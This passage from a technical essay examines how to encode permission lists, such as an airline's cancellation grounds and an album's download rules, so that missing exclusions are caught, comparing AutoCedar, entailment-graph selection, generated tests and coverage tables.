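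The purpose of the ban also matters. If basic economy is cheap because it lacks flexibility, a customer who pays for an upgrade has bought that flexibility, and the airline loses nothing. If the airline wants passengers who book its cheapest tickets to stay on their original flights, the upgrade defeats the ban's purpose.

The answer key is limited evidence of what the policy's writers wanted. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the original version of the airline test warns that 24 of its 50 tasks have known problems, including wrong answer keys and contradictions in the policy. And if the writers never thought of the upgrade, the key doesn't reflect a decision about it. Anthropic has the better case on the wording, since the policy expressly permits a cabin change and restricts flight changes only for basic economy. The airline might still want to prohibit this workaround once it learned of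 it.

The usual remedies for an unstated exclusion would not have stopped this customer from upgrading his basic economy ticket and then changing his flights. Default deny, which forbids whatever the rules don't permit, stops the customer who booked three weeks ago because she has no ground for cancelling. It doesn't stop him, because he has permission for each step and only the combination is in doubt. Completing the rule to read "the agent may change flights if and only if the ticket is not basic economy" doesn't help either, because his ticket is no longer basic economy after the upgrade. The airline would need a rule about the reservation's history, such as a ban on changing flights for any reservation originally sold as basic economy. A checker could enforce that rule only if the record kept the original class.

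### Reading an explicit prohibition

An author who finds a gap like this will usually add a sentence containing "not". Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, give a reason to check how the agent reads that sentence. They gave 16 models 14 moral dilemmas and asked whether each model agreed with a proposal about what to do. In one dilemma, a repairman can't afford surgery for his daughter and could easily rob a store. Some prompts proposed that he should rob it, and others that he should not. A consistent model that agrees with one proposal should disagree with the other.

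Four small open-weight models, with 1 to 4 billion parameters, endorsed the action 24% of the time when the proposal said "should" and 77% of the time when it said "should not". They endorsed it 100% of the time when the proposal said that he should not save his daughter if it means he must rob the store, but this longer wording changes more than the negation.

The 77% is an upper limit. Elkins and Chun counted disagreement with "he should not rob the store" as endorsing the robbery, but someone who disagrees may think only that robbing it isn't prohibited, which is weak permission rather than approval. People who read a sample of 198 answers from all the models found that 38% of the apparent endorsements were not genuine. In many of these, the model's explanation contradicted its one-word endorsement. The prompt format required the answer before the explanation, which probably made such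 contradictions more common.

Judging whether a desperate man should steal, as in these dilemmas, is also different from obeying a company policy such as "do not cancel after 24 hours". Elkins and Chun say that they didn't test whether models comply with instructions, so their results don't show that agents ignore 77% of prohibitions, or any particular share. But some models responded to "should not" much as they responded to "should", so adding a prohibition to a prompt doesn't guarantee that the model will interpret it correctly.

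Larger commercial models were steadier, but not uniformly. Under simple negation, apparent endorsement rose from 25% to 34% for the American models and fell from 37% to 21% for the Chinese ones. In the robbery dilemma, the American models' rate rose from 40% to 98%. Across all four wordings, the gap between a model's highest and lowest rate was 18 percentage points for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, 37 for GPT-5.2, 42 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 71 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Reasoning before answering seems to narrow the gap, which was 47 points for Grok 4.1 without reasoning and 20 with it.

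## Recording whether a list of permissions is complete

An author can add a prohibition only after noticing that it is missing. *AutoCedar*, a system that writes Cedar policies from ordinary documents, addresses this problem before it writes any policy. Vatsa and Eiers, who had earlier tested how well models rebuild access policies from English, developed it with two colleagues. For each kind of request in a document, the system records whether the list of permissions is exhaustive (meant to be complete) or open (leaving room for further permissions). Kowalski proposed similar declarations for legislation in 1989.

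### From a document to a target

The team's example is a policy for a music album, with permissions for band members and the producer, an embargo, and a sentence that denies everything else. A simplified version could read:

- Band members may download the album.
- The producer may download the album.
- Nobody may download the album during the embargo.
- Deny everything else.

AutoCedar turns a document like this into a policy in five steps:

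1. A language model proposes a vocabulary, which lists the people, things, actions and facts that the policy can mention. The album needs a download action, a group of band members, a producer and a record of whether the embargo is in force. The vocabulary doesn't permit anything by itself.
2. The system maps each sentence to the requests it constrains. Here, all four sentences constrain downloads.
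3. The model writes one condition per sentence, such as "the person is a band member". A reviewer reads the condition in plain English and accepts or rejects it.
4. The system calculates a target from the approved conditions.
5. A model writes a Cedar policy, and a verifier compares it with the target. If the policy fails, the model receives details of the failure and tries again, but it can't change the target.

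A condition must also pass mechanical checks, which catch conditions that no request could meet and mismatches such as comparing a staff member's identity with a patient's. If a condition needs a fact that the vocabulary lacks, the system repairs the vocabulary before showing the condition to the reviewer.

### Floors and ceilings

The target has two kinds of boundary. A floor is a set of requests that the policy must allow, and a ceiling is the most that it may allow. If *F* is the floor, *C* the ceiling and *P* the policy, the verifier checks that

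*F* → *P* and *P* → *C*

Like the equivalence check for Amazon's cloud policies, this check searches for exceptions. The policy wrongly refuses any request that satisfies *F* ∧ ¬*P* and wrongly allows any request that satisfies *P* ∧ ¬*C*.

For downloads, let *m* mean that the person is a band member, *p* that the person is the producer, and *e* that the embargo is in force. Each permission gives a floor once the embargo is taken into account: *m* ∧ ¬*e* for band members and *p* ∧ ¬*e* for the producer. The ceiling depends on whether the list is complete:

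- If the list is exhaustive, the ceiling is the union of the floors, (*m* ∧ ¬*e*) ∨ (*p* ∧ ¬*e*).
- If the list is open, only the stated restrictions limit the policy, so the ceiling is ¬*e*.

The album policy ends with "Deny everything else", so its list is exhaustive. The combined floor and the ceiling are then the same set, which leaves room for only one set of decisions:

*P* ↔ ((*m* ∨ *p*) ∧ ¬*e*)

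This is Clark's completion with an exception, the same form as the completed cancellation rule. Here somebody has stated that the list is complete, whereas a program that completes every list assumes that it is.

Without the last sentence, the other three conditions and both floors stay the same, but the text no longer settles whether anyone else may download the album. AutoCedar therefore prompts a reviewer to say whether the list is exhaustive or open. It does this once for downloads as a whole, not once per sentence, which avoids the mistake of giving each ground its own "only". If the reviewer answers "exhaustive", the target is the same as before; if "open", the ceiling rises to ¬*e*.

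| Request to download | Exhaustive list | Open list |
|---|---|---|
| band member, no embargo | must allow | must allow |
| producer, no embargo | must allow | must allow |
| journalist, no embargo | must refuse | **undecided** |
| anyone, during the embargo | must refuse | must refuse |

With an open list, a policy passes whether it allows the journalist or refuses her. But Cedar has no "undecided" verdict, so the outcome depends on the policy the model writes. If the model writes permits only for the band and the producer, Cedar refuses her by default. A later version that lets everybody download the album would also pass.

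The airline's cancellation policy resembles the album policy without its last sentence. AutoCedar would presumably prompt the airline with separate questions about cancellations and name corrections, and the airline could answer "exhaustive" to one and "open" to the other.

### A candidate that allows too much

Suppose the list is exhaustive and the model proposes this policy:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"download", resource)
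unless { resource.embargoed };
```

It allows everything it must and respects the embargo, but it also lets the whole world download the album afterwards. The verifier searches for a request that satisfies *P* ∧ ¬*C* and returns a counterexample along these lines:

| Part of the request | Value |
|---|---|
| person | a journalist, neither a band member nor the producer |
| action | download |
| album | not under embargo |
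| candidate policy | allows |
| ceiling | refuses |

AutoCedar sends the model this counterexample along with an instruction to tighten the policy. If the candidate had permitted only band members, the verifier would have returned a request from the producer, and AutoCedar would have instructed the model to loosen the policy. The model needs the instruction because a counterexample alone doesn't show whether the policy is too loose or too tight. Without it, the model might respond to the journalist's request by making sure she can download the album.

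The system also keeps a history of failed attempts and alerts the model if it is alternating between two mistakes. A policy that permits the band and the producer, except during the embargo, passes both checks. With an open list, the first candidate would also have passed, and nobody would have seen the journalist's request.

A simpler design would be to write "this list is exhaustive" in a prompt and let a model apply it. In *ClosureBench*, Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi (2026) tested whether models follow such statements. In one case, a service may go live if it has passed its tests and been approved, but the record doesn't mention approval. The prompt contained one of three instructions: treat missing facts as unknown, as false, or as false only for listed topics.

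The third instruction is closest to recording which lists are exhaustive, and models had the most trouble with it. When the topic was on the list, the correct answer was "false", but five of the six models gave it in only 5% to 62% of cases. Several of them mostly answered "unknown" instead. The sixth, Llama 4 Maverick, was right 99.7% of the time. When models had to choose an action, the same five asked for more information in 21% to 46% of the cases where they should have refused.

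The test didn't include the strongest models, which might well do better. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol followed every stated reading of "not" in Bao and colleagues' experiment. But AutoCedar doesn't rely on this ability to enforce the answer, because it calculates the ceiling and the verifier applies it.

### How well it works

The team tested AutoCedar on CedarBench, its own benchmark of 221 tasks. Of these, 79 are variations on official Cedar examples such as hotel chains and streaming services. The team wrote the other 142 by hand, on topics such as delegation and emergency access. AutoCedar solved all 221 tasks with GPT-5.5, averaging 1.67 attempts and costing about four cents per task. It also solved them all with the smaller Haiku 4.5, averaging 2.51 attempts and about two cents per task.

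These perfect scores are less impressive because every CedarBench task comes with its vocabulary and boundaries. AutoCedar had to find a policy that fitted a given target, not work out the target from a document. The task still isn't trivial. When GPT-5.5 wrote policies directly with the same vocabulary, it met all the boundaries on 176 tasks, and Haiku 4.5 did so on 3.

On 100 of the tasks, the team added parts of the system one at a time, using GPT-5.5:

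| What the model received | Tasks solved | Average violations left |
|---|---|---|
| description and vocabulary | 85 | 15.58 |
| boundaries as well, one attempt | 84 | 0.27 |
| repeated attempts with plain verifier feedback | 94 | 0.10 |
| repeated attempts with AutoCedar's full feedback | 100 | 0 |

Showing the model the boundaries didn't help it solve more tasks on the first attempt, but did make its failures far less severe. This result is the closest the experiments come to measuring the value of a ceiling, but it doesn't isolate the ceiling's effect, because the team added ceilings at the same time as floors and a check that approved tasks remain possible.

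A further test used 182 requests from the requirements of a medical-records system, a course-registration system and a conference-management system. AutoCedar decided all of them correctly. After small syntax repairs, GPT-5.5's policy for the conference system got 10 of 68 wrong, and these errors matched the ceilings it had violated. Its course-registration policy got 4 of 76 wrong by denying valid registrations. A model writing policies directly can therefore permit too much or too little, even within one small set of documents.

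However, the team kept only requests whose answers the text determined. That is a sensible way to get reliable answers, but it leaves out cases like the journalist's, where the text permits some people and does not mention anyone else.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of recording whether a list is complete. AutoCedar's advantage could come from the vocabulary, the reviewed conditions, the verifier's feedback or the recorded choice between exhaustive and open lists. To separate them, researchers could take documents with a sentence that closes the list, delete that sentence, and compare the policies produced when the system is given the right answer, the wrong answer or no answer about whether the list is complete.

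### When the recorded answer is wrong

The verifier enforces whatever the reviewer approved. Suppose the album's list is open, because a separate contract lets the record company's lawyer download the album. If the reviewer calls the list exhaustive, the verifier will reject every policy that gives her access. If the list is in fact exhaustive and the reviewer calls it open, the policy that admits the journalist will pass. The team acknowledges that if a requirement is missing from the document, or a reviewer approves the wrong condition, the system will check the wrong boundary.

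In *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control*, Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati (2026) measured how often people and models wrongly read exclusions into policies. One of the researchers read plain-English descriptions of five public access policies and turned apparent restrictions into prohibitions. They then checked each prohibition against the policy's full formal rules. The researcher had read 12 plain permissions as exclusive, and 7 of these led to prohibitions that blocked requests the policy grants. Prohibitions based on explicit restrictions, such as "only", were no more accurate, and 16 of 23 were wrong.

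Three Claude models that saw only the descriptions made the same mistake in 50% to 66% of their explicit restrictions. On the two policies that contained such restrictions, enforcing everything the researcher or any one model had written would have blocked 16% to 78% of the requests that should go through.

Other rules in the policy allowed 97% of the wrongly blocked requests. For example, one sentence allows only the sales department to send, view or search invoices, but a later rule lets auditors read them.

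AutoCedar should handle this better because it analyzes all the sentences about one kind of request together. Its mechanical checks also test for a floor that lies outside the ceiling for the same action. If the sales sentence sets a ceiling on viewing invoices and the auditors' rule sets a floor, the checks should find the conflict before a model writes any policy. But they can't find a conflict with a rule in a document that nobody supplied.

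The system also has to group requests correctly. In another of the policies, one company lets only its provisioning team receive stock-refill notifications, and a second company lets only its technical-support team receive them. Each restriction makes sense within its own company, but the two would contradict each other if the system treated all stock-refill notifications as one kind of request.

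### Who answers the question

In benchmark runs, a simulated reviewer may replace a person. The team says this is only for measurement and that the system's guarantee depends on human approval. But a company could easily be tempted to let a model do the reviewing, and models approve too much. In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), GPT-5.3 Codex judged formal specifications it had written for programming problems and accepted 49 of the 191 that failed the benchmark's tests.

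People have a similar weakness. *STL* (2023) reports an experiment in which 62 people judged whether sets of logical constraints would keep an agent safe and let it complete its task. They were inclined to approve the constraints, which made them more accurate on valid sets and less accurate on invalid ones. They also tended to be overconfident, especially those who already knew formal methods.

AutoCedar's reviewers read English instead of formulas, which probably helps. In *claimcheck*, Amster and Baker (2026) found a related advantage for model reviewers. One model translated a formal specification back into English without seeing the original requirement, and another judged whether the translation matched the requirement. The judge scored 1.4 to 4.5 points lower when it also saw the formal specification.

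In English, "Band members may download the album" reads the same whether the list of permissions is complete or open, so a reviewer who assumes it is complete will approve the sentence either way. Asking separately about completeness forces the reviewer to notice the choice, but the question is abstract.

A concrete case may be easier to judge. In *Sketch-based Access Control* (2026), participants drew up access rules and then read short scenarios that tested the rules' limits. One participant had given access to "friends", but restricted the rule to explicitly approved friends after reading about a friend of a friend who wanted access.

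AutoCedar can already show a reviewer a concrete request that two possible encodings of the same intent would treat differently. It could also show the reviewer a journalist's request to download the album after the embargo, and the reviewer could say whether to allow it. A "yes" would show that the list isn't complete, but a "no" would exclude only the journalist and leave open whether the record company's lawyer may download the album. The reviewer would then still have to say whether the list is complete.

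AutoCedar asks the reviewer about completeness only for requests that some sentence in the document constrains. If no sentence mentions deleting the album, the target has no boundary for deletions. Cedar will refuse them by default as long as no permit covers them. But if the model writes the band's permission without naming an action, the permission will cover deletions as well as downloads. The verifier won't flag the deletions, and the reviewer won't get a question about them.

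## Finding rules that are too weak

AutoCedar's verifier can detect when a policy allows too much because a reviewer has already approved a ceiling for it. But someone checking a draft encoding of the airline's cancellation list usually has only the draft and the written policy. They can still look for a missing exclusion by comparing the draft with other possible encodings, testing cases where none of the listed grounds applies, or listing every case in a table.

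### Ordering formulas by strength

A language model that formalises the same sentence ten times may produce several formulas that aren't equivalent. A common choice is the most frequent one. Acar and Goldweber (2026), in *Safe Autoformalization*, choose by logical strength instead. One formula is stronger than another if it implies the other but not vice versa, so it allows fewer situations. If *g* means "at least one ground holds", then *c* ↔ *g* is stronger than *g* → *c*.

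The right strength depends on how people will use the formula. A formula that a checker enforces must be at least as strong as the rule's author intended, so that the author would accept everything it allows. A weaker formula lets forbidden actions through, while a stronger one, which Acar and Goldweber call safe but conservative, blocks some legitimate actions. The opposite holds for someone who relies on a rule that others enforce. For example, a travel agent advising clients needs a formula no stronger than the airline intended, such as "if a ground holds, you may cancel".

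The method has five steps:

1. A language model writes a pool of candidate formulas, ten in the experiments.
2. A solver merges equivalent candidates and works out which ones imply which. The result is an entailment graph, with an arrow from each candidate to every weaker one that it implies.
3. A downward search starts from the strongest candidates. It moves to a weaker one if the extra situations this allows still satisfy the written statement, and it returns the weakest candidates that are safe to enforce.
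4. An upward search starts from the weakest candidates. It moves to a stronger one if the statement guarantees what the stronger one adds, and it returns the strongest candidates that are safe to rely on.
5. The solver combines the two results into an ambiguity residue, a formula for the situations that the upward result allows and the downward result doesn't.

The statement is in English, so a language model has to judge each move in the searches. But the solver calculates exactly what the model must judge. For an arrow from a stronger formula *u* to a weaker formula *v*, it produces two formulas:

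- the residual, *v* → *u*, which is the least that someone must add to *v* to get *u*
- the co-residual, *v* ∧ ¬*u*, which describes the situations that *v* allows and *u* doesn't

Acar and Goldweber's method fits the airline's list well, though they don't discuss cancellation policies. Let *u* be *c* ↔ *g* and *v* be *g* → *c*. The residual simplifies to *c* → *g*, which is the missing prohibition: a customer may cancel only if some ground holds. The co-residual simplifies to *c* ∧ ¬*g*, the case the airline didn't intend, in which a customer may cancel without any ground.

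The downward search starts at *c* ↔ *g*. It can weaken this rule only if the model judges that allowing a cancellation without any ground still complies with the policy. A model that reads the list as complete rejects this, so the search stays at *c* ↔ *g*. The upward search starts at *g* → *c* and adds *c* → *g* if the model judges that the policy guarantees it. A model that reads the list as complete accepts this, so the upward search also reaches *c* ↔ *g*. The two results agree, and the residue is empty.

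If a model can't determine whether the list is complete, it should reject both moves. The searches then stop at different formulas, and the residue is *c* ∧ ¬*g*, where a customer cancels without a ground. The airline can resolve this by deciding whether to allow such cancellations. In AutoCedar, much the same question comes up for every list that isn't explicitly complete, whereas here it comes up only if the candidates differ and the model can't choose between them.

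The model also receives background information, which Acar and Goldweber call the context. The airline's context could include the policy's warning to check the rules before cancelling, which suggests that the list is complete. The graph doesn't depend on the context, so the same graph can be used with several contexts. In one of Acar and Goldweber's examples, a company's rule is that "all requests to the payment service must be authenticated". The residue is empty if the service has to meet the card industry's security standard, but if the service runs on a trusted internal network, the residue includes a service that checks no credentials but hasn't yet received any requests.

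### How often the graph selects a safe formula

Acar and Goldweber tested the method on 64 written requirements for Amazon's cloud (AWS). For 44 of them, all the candidates were equivalent. For the other 20, an expert judged the selections after deploying compliant and non-compliant configurations to see which ones AWS accepted.

| How the formula was chosen | Matches the expert's | Safe but too strict | Unsafe | Nothing selected |
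|---|---|---|---|---|
| entailment graph | 18 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| self-consistency (a model picks the most consistent candidate) | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| majority vote | 8 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| same model, without the graph | 6 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

One requirement was that every method in a programming interface have logging enabled. Four of the ten candidates accepted an interface with no methods, because "every method has logging" is then trivially true. Three required at least one method. A majority vote chose the first group, although AWS treats an interface without logging as a violation. The downward search stopped at the stricter formula, and the residue was "there are no methods".

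In the last row of the table, the model judged separately whether each candidate was strong enough. It made many more mistakes this way than when it judged only the difference between two neighbouring candidates. Its answers were also inconsistent for 3 of the 20 requirements, where it accepted a weaker formula and rejected a stronger one that implied it.

The graph doesn't help if the pool lacks a suitable formula. If all ten candidates for the airline's rule were versions of *g* → *c*, there would be no stricter formula to choose. In theory the method should then report that no candidate is strong enough, but the implementation treats the strongest candidates as good enough without checking them.

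This shortcut caused most of the known failures in a larger study of 152 statements, which included altered versions of the original requirements. Ten pools had no adequate candidate, and for each one the program returned a formula that was too weak. In three more cases the model wrongly approved a weaker formula. That makes at least 13 unsafe formulas, 10 of which the program would have avoided by correctly returning nothing. There may be others, because the researchers inspected only the selections that Claude Opus 4.6 had flagged. That model had also written the candidates and judged the moves, so it could have repeated its own misreadings.

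One of the three errors closely resembles the airline's problem. The statement required code written directly into a template to name a particular entry point, "(Node.js and Python only)". AWS accepts such code only in those two languages, but the model treated the parenthesis as limiting where the requirement applies. The selected formula therefore constrained Node.js and Python and left every other language unrestricted. A template containing Java code would pass the check and then fail to deploy.

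Acar and Goldweber prove that the selected formula is safe if the model never approves a move it should reject, however poor the pool is. Wrongly rejecting a move only makes the result stricter. To see how often the condition holds, they used a solver to recheck the 30 moves the model had approved in the 20 expert-judged cases. Of these approvals, 22 were correct and 1 was wrong, and the solver couldn't decide the other 7 because some of the relevant facts were only in English. The result is encouraging, but the sample is small.

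Safety in this sense is also easy to achieve by being strict. Joining all the candidates in a pool with "and" would have passed the automated safety check on all 152 statements, so the 18 exact matches are better evidence for the method than the absence of unsafe selections.

### Testing what happens when the condition is false

Testers can find a missing exclusion without a second formula by running the draft on concrete cases and comparing its decisions with the ones they expect. The airline's one-way rules pass every positive test, where a ground holds, and fail only negative tests, where no ground holds.

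*Automatic Creation of Acceptance Tests by Extracting Conditionals from Requirements* (Fischbach, Frattini and colleagues, 2022) describes a program called CiRA that derives positive and negative tests from ordinary sentences. CiRA finds conditional sentences, identifies their causes and effects, and links them in a cause-effect graph, from which it derives a small set of tests. For "If A is valid and B is false, then C is true", it produces one positive test and two negative ones.

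The user must choose whether CiRA treats "if" as one-way or as "if and only if". It generates only positive tests for the first reading and adds negative tests for the second. Fischbach and colleagues offer both because their earlier survey found practitioners almost evenly divided between them.

When "or" joins the conditions, a negative test must make all of them false. Five tests are enough for the airline's four grounds, one for each ground on its own and one with no ground. The table shows how three encodings from earlier sections perform under a consistency test.

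| Test | Expected | One-way rules | Each rule with its own converse | Completed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| exactly one ground holds (four tests) | allow | allow | **block** | allow |
| no ground holds | block | **allow** | block | block |

Only the last test reveals the missing exclusion, and CiRA leaves that test out under the one-way reading of "if". A tester who takes "if" literally will therefore never see the encoding fail.

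Fischbach and colleagues compared CiRA's tests with 578 manually written tests from the insurer Allianz, the telecoms company Ericsson and the car-parts maker Kostal. CiRA reproduced 71.8% of them and generated 136 tests that the companies didn't have. Test designers at the companies judged 80 of these additional tests relevant, and 67 of those 80 were negative tests. People who write tests by hand evidently tend to overlook the negative case, much as people who review formulas do.

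The designers rejected the other 56 new tests, 36 of them because the situation couldn't arise in practice. For example, if an airline's encoding had a separate yes-or-no statement for each cabin class, the program could generate a booking in no class at all. At Allianz 47 of the 58 new tests were relevant, but at Ericsson only 10 of 47 were.

CiRA processes one sentence at a time, so given only "you may cancel within 24 hours of booking", it would produce a test in which the airline refuses to let a business-class customer cancel 30 hours after booking. But when it failed to reproduce tests, the main reason was that the test designers knew things the written requirements omitted. A newer language model would probably identify conditionals more reliably, but it couldn't recover a ground for cancelling that isn't in any document it has.

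### Tests that language models write

The pipeline in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* generates a positive and a negative test for each policy it writes. Language models sometimes propose a faulty negative test. In a test of access by non-owners, for example, they may give the record's owner and the requester the same identity. The pipeline therefore checks each negative test against the conditions in the draft policy, and if the test satisfies all of them, the pipeline changes it so that one condition fails.

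This repair can remove the test that would have exposed a rule that is too weak. Suppose a draft lets customers cancel if they have bought any insurance, although the policy requires insurance that covers their reason for cancelling. A good negative test would use a customer whose insurance doesn't cover her reason. She satisfies the draft's condition, so the pipeline would treat the test as faulty and might replace her with a customer who has no insurance. The draft doesn't allow that customer to cancel, so it passes the new test. The developers plan to separate test writing from policy writing to reduce the risk that both contain the same error.

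Negative tests can also pass when a prohibition is missing. Among the policies that a model wrote directly from a single prompt, eight should have contained a prohibition, but five of those had no working one. Only 3 of the 77 policies in that comparison failed their negative tests, so at least two of the five passed. They probably passed because of default deny, which refuses any request that no rule permits. Those requests would no longer be refused if someone added a permission broad enough to cover them.

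*Reparo* uses one set of models to write the policy and a different set to write tests from the same code, comments and documentation. Each test cites the lines that support its expected decision. If the material supports both outcomes, the models write a pair of tests that differ in a single condition, such as who owns a book. Reviewers checked 390 of the tests and found 91.5% to 96.9% correct, depending on the group.

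Requiring evidence for each test reduces invented restrictions. But like a strict faithfulness check, it may reject the negative test that the airline needs, unless the model treats the list itself as evidence that cases not on the list are excluded.

*Reparo*'s bookshop example shows why failed tests call for some caution. In the example, publishers may view their own books. According to one generated test, the policy should have refused a user's request for a particular book, but the policy allowed it. When a model rechecked the evidence, it found a code comment that gave this user access, so the test was wrong.

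A test writer can also look directly for cases that a policy doesn't address. In *Sketch-based Access Control*, the prompt for generating test scenarios instructs the model to identify two to five factors that could vary in each policy and to list any conditions the policy doesn't address. For the airline, the four grounds would be natural factors to vary, and "no ground applies" should appear on the list of unaddressed conditions, though the model may fail to list it.

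### Comparing tests with a second model of the manual

Checks on an AI agent's whole sequence of tool calls can be too weak in the same way as a policy. *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) generates such checks from written manuals. In its example, an employee needs a monitor that is in stock, so the agent should assign someone to fetch it from the warehouse. If the checks require this step but don't forbid a purchase order, an agent that also orders a monitor will pass.

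A language model writes the checks and then separately writes a formal model of what the manual allows. To find gaps in the checks, the Z3 solver searches for a sequence of up to 16 tool calls that passes every check but violates the formal model. If it finds one, either the checks are too weak or the formal model is too strict, and a language model decides which to repair. To find checks that are too strict, a second search looks for sequences that the formal model allows and only one check rejects.

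Anand and colleagues list a missing "must not call" check among the errors the first search can reveal. But as they define it, the search looks only for violations by tools that some check already mentions, and they assume that the agent uses all other tools correctly. If no check mentions purchase orders, the search can't reveal that the ban is missing.

The method also depends on the two versions containing different mistakes. If the language model misses an exclusion both times, Z3 reports no conflict between the checks and the formal model. The researchers found no case of this when they reviewed the tests that had passed automatically. Their final set contains 285 of the 703 generated tests, including 57 of 80 for the airline policy. They didn't review the conflicts that remained unresolved, so keeping more of the tests would take considerable human work.

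### A table with an "otherwise" row

A table can cover every case, whereas tests sample only a few. In 1996 Constance Heitmeyer and colleagues described automated checks for tables of software requirements. A coverage check confirms that every combination of conditions falls under some row, and a disjointness check confirms that none falls under more than one.

Here is such a table for the airline, including the exception for customers who have already flown part of the trip. A dash means the answer doesn't matter.

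| Row | Flown part of trip | Booked within 24 hours | Airline cancelled | Business class | Insurance covers reason | Decision | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | – | – | – | – | don't cancel; hand over to a human | 16 |
| 2 | no | yes | – | – | – | allow | 8 |
| 3 | no | no | yes | – | – | allow | 4 |
| 4 | no | no | no | yes | – | allow | 2 |
| 5 | no | no | no | no | yes | allow | 1 |
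| 6 (otherwise) | no | no | no | no | no | refuse | 1 |

The last column adds up to all 32 combinations, and no two rows overlap. A solver can confirm both properties. If *r*₁ to *r*₆ are the conditions for the six rows, coverage means that

¬*r*₁ ∧ ¬*r*₂ ∧ ¬*r*₃ ∧ ¬*r*₄ ∧ ¬*r*₅ ∧ ¬*r*₆

is unsatisfiable. Disjointness means that *r*ᵢ ∧ *r*ⱼ is unsatisfiable for every pair of different rows.

If the author stops after row 5, as the written policy does, the coverage formula is satisfiable, and the solver returns the combination in which all five answers are "no". This combination covers the customer with the three-week-old economy booking. The solver finds the gap without anyone having to suspect it beforehand or a language model having to interpret the policy. A consistency test on the one-way formulas would not have found it.

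The table also reveals smaller gaps. If one row applies to bookings less than 24 hours old and another to bookings more than 24 hours old, neither covers a booking made exactly 24 hours ago. An author can also expose missing facts by allowing "unknown" in the insurance column. Rows 1 to 4 don't depend on insurance, so the only new uncovered case is a customer who has no other ground and whose insurance status is unknown. The author can then add a row that requires the agent to find out.

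Coverage doesn't show that the decisions are right, though, or that the table has the right columns. A customer whose flight the airline postponed by two days falls under row 6, and the agent refuses her because the table has no column for delays. With an "otherwise" row that covers whatever the other rows leave out, the coverage check always passes, even if the author never considered those cases. It is safer to run the check first without that row, look at the uncovered cases, and decide whether they all deserve the same answer.

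Authors can put the same decision into a sentence instead of a table. After listing the four grounds, the airline could write, "Otherwise, the agent must not cancel the booking." Together with the list, this sentence gives the completed rule, *c* ↔ *g*. Because "otherwise" follows the whole list, an encoder is less likely to add a separate exclusion for each ground. The sentence should apply only to cancellations, so that it doesn't also prohibit name corrections, and it has to mention any exception elsewhere in the policy that permits a cancellation.

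### Which errors each method finds

The methods find different errors, as four faulty encodings of the cancellation rule show.

| Error in the encoding | Entailment graph | Generated tests | Case table |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing excludes customers without a ground | reveals it if the pool has a stricter formula and the model judges correctly | reveal it if one test has no ground | reveals it as an uncovered case |
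| each ground has its own exclusion | counts it as safe, but selects the correct formula if the pool has it and the model judges correctly | positive tests reveal it | reveals it as overlapping rows |
| any insurance is enough | reveals it if the pool has the stricter condition and the model judges correctly | reveal it if a test uses insurance that doesn't cover the reason | misses it |
| a ground from another document is missing | counts it as safe | reveal it only if the test writer has that document | misses it |

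A coverage check is the most dependable way to find the error in the first row, because it doesn't require judging what the airline meant. It is also the method least able to detect a wrong condition, so an author who has written a complete table still needs tests, preferably written by someone who hasn't seen the encoding.

The methods also require different work from people. With an entailment graph, someone has to resolve any remaining ambiguity, and the larger study suggests that someone should also check whether the selected formula is strong enough. People also have to filter generated tests, and designers in the case study discarded 56 of the 136 new ones. A case table requires a decision for every row, which takes a few minutes for the airline's six. Thirty yes-or-no conditions have more than a billion combinations, and although dashes can reduce the number of rows, the table may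 still be too long for anyone to review carefully.
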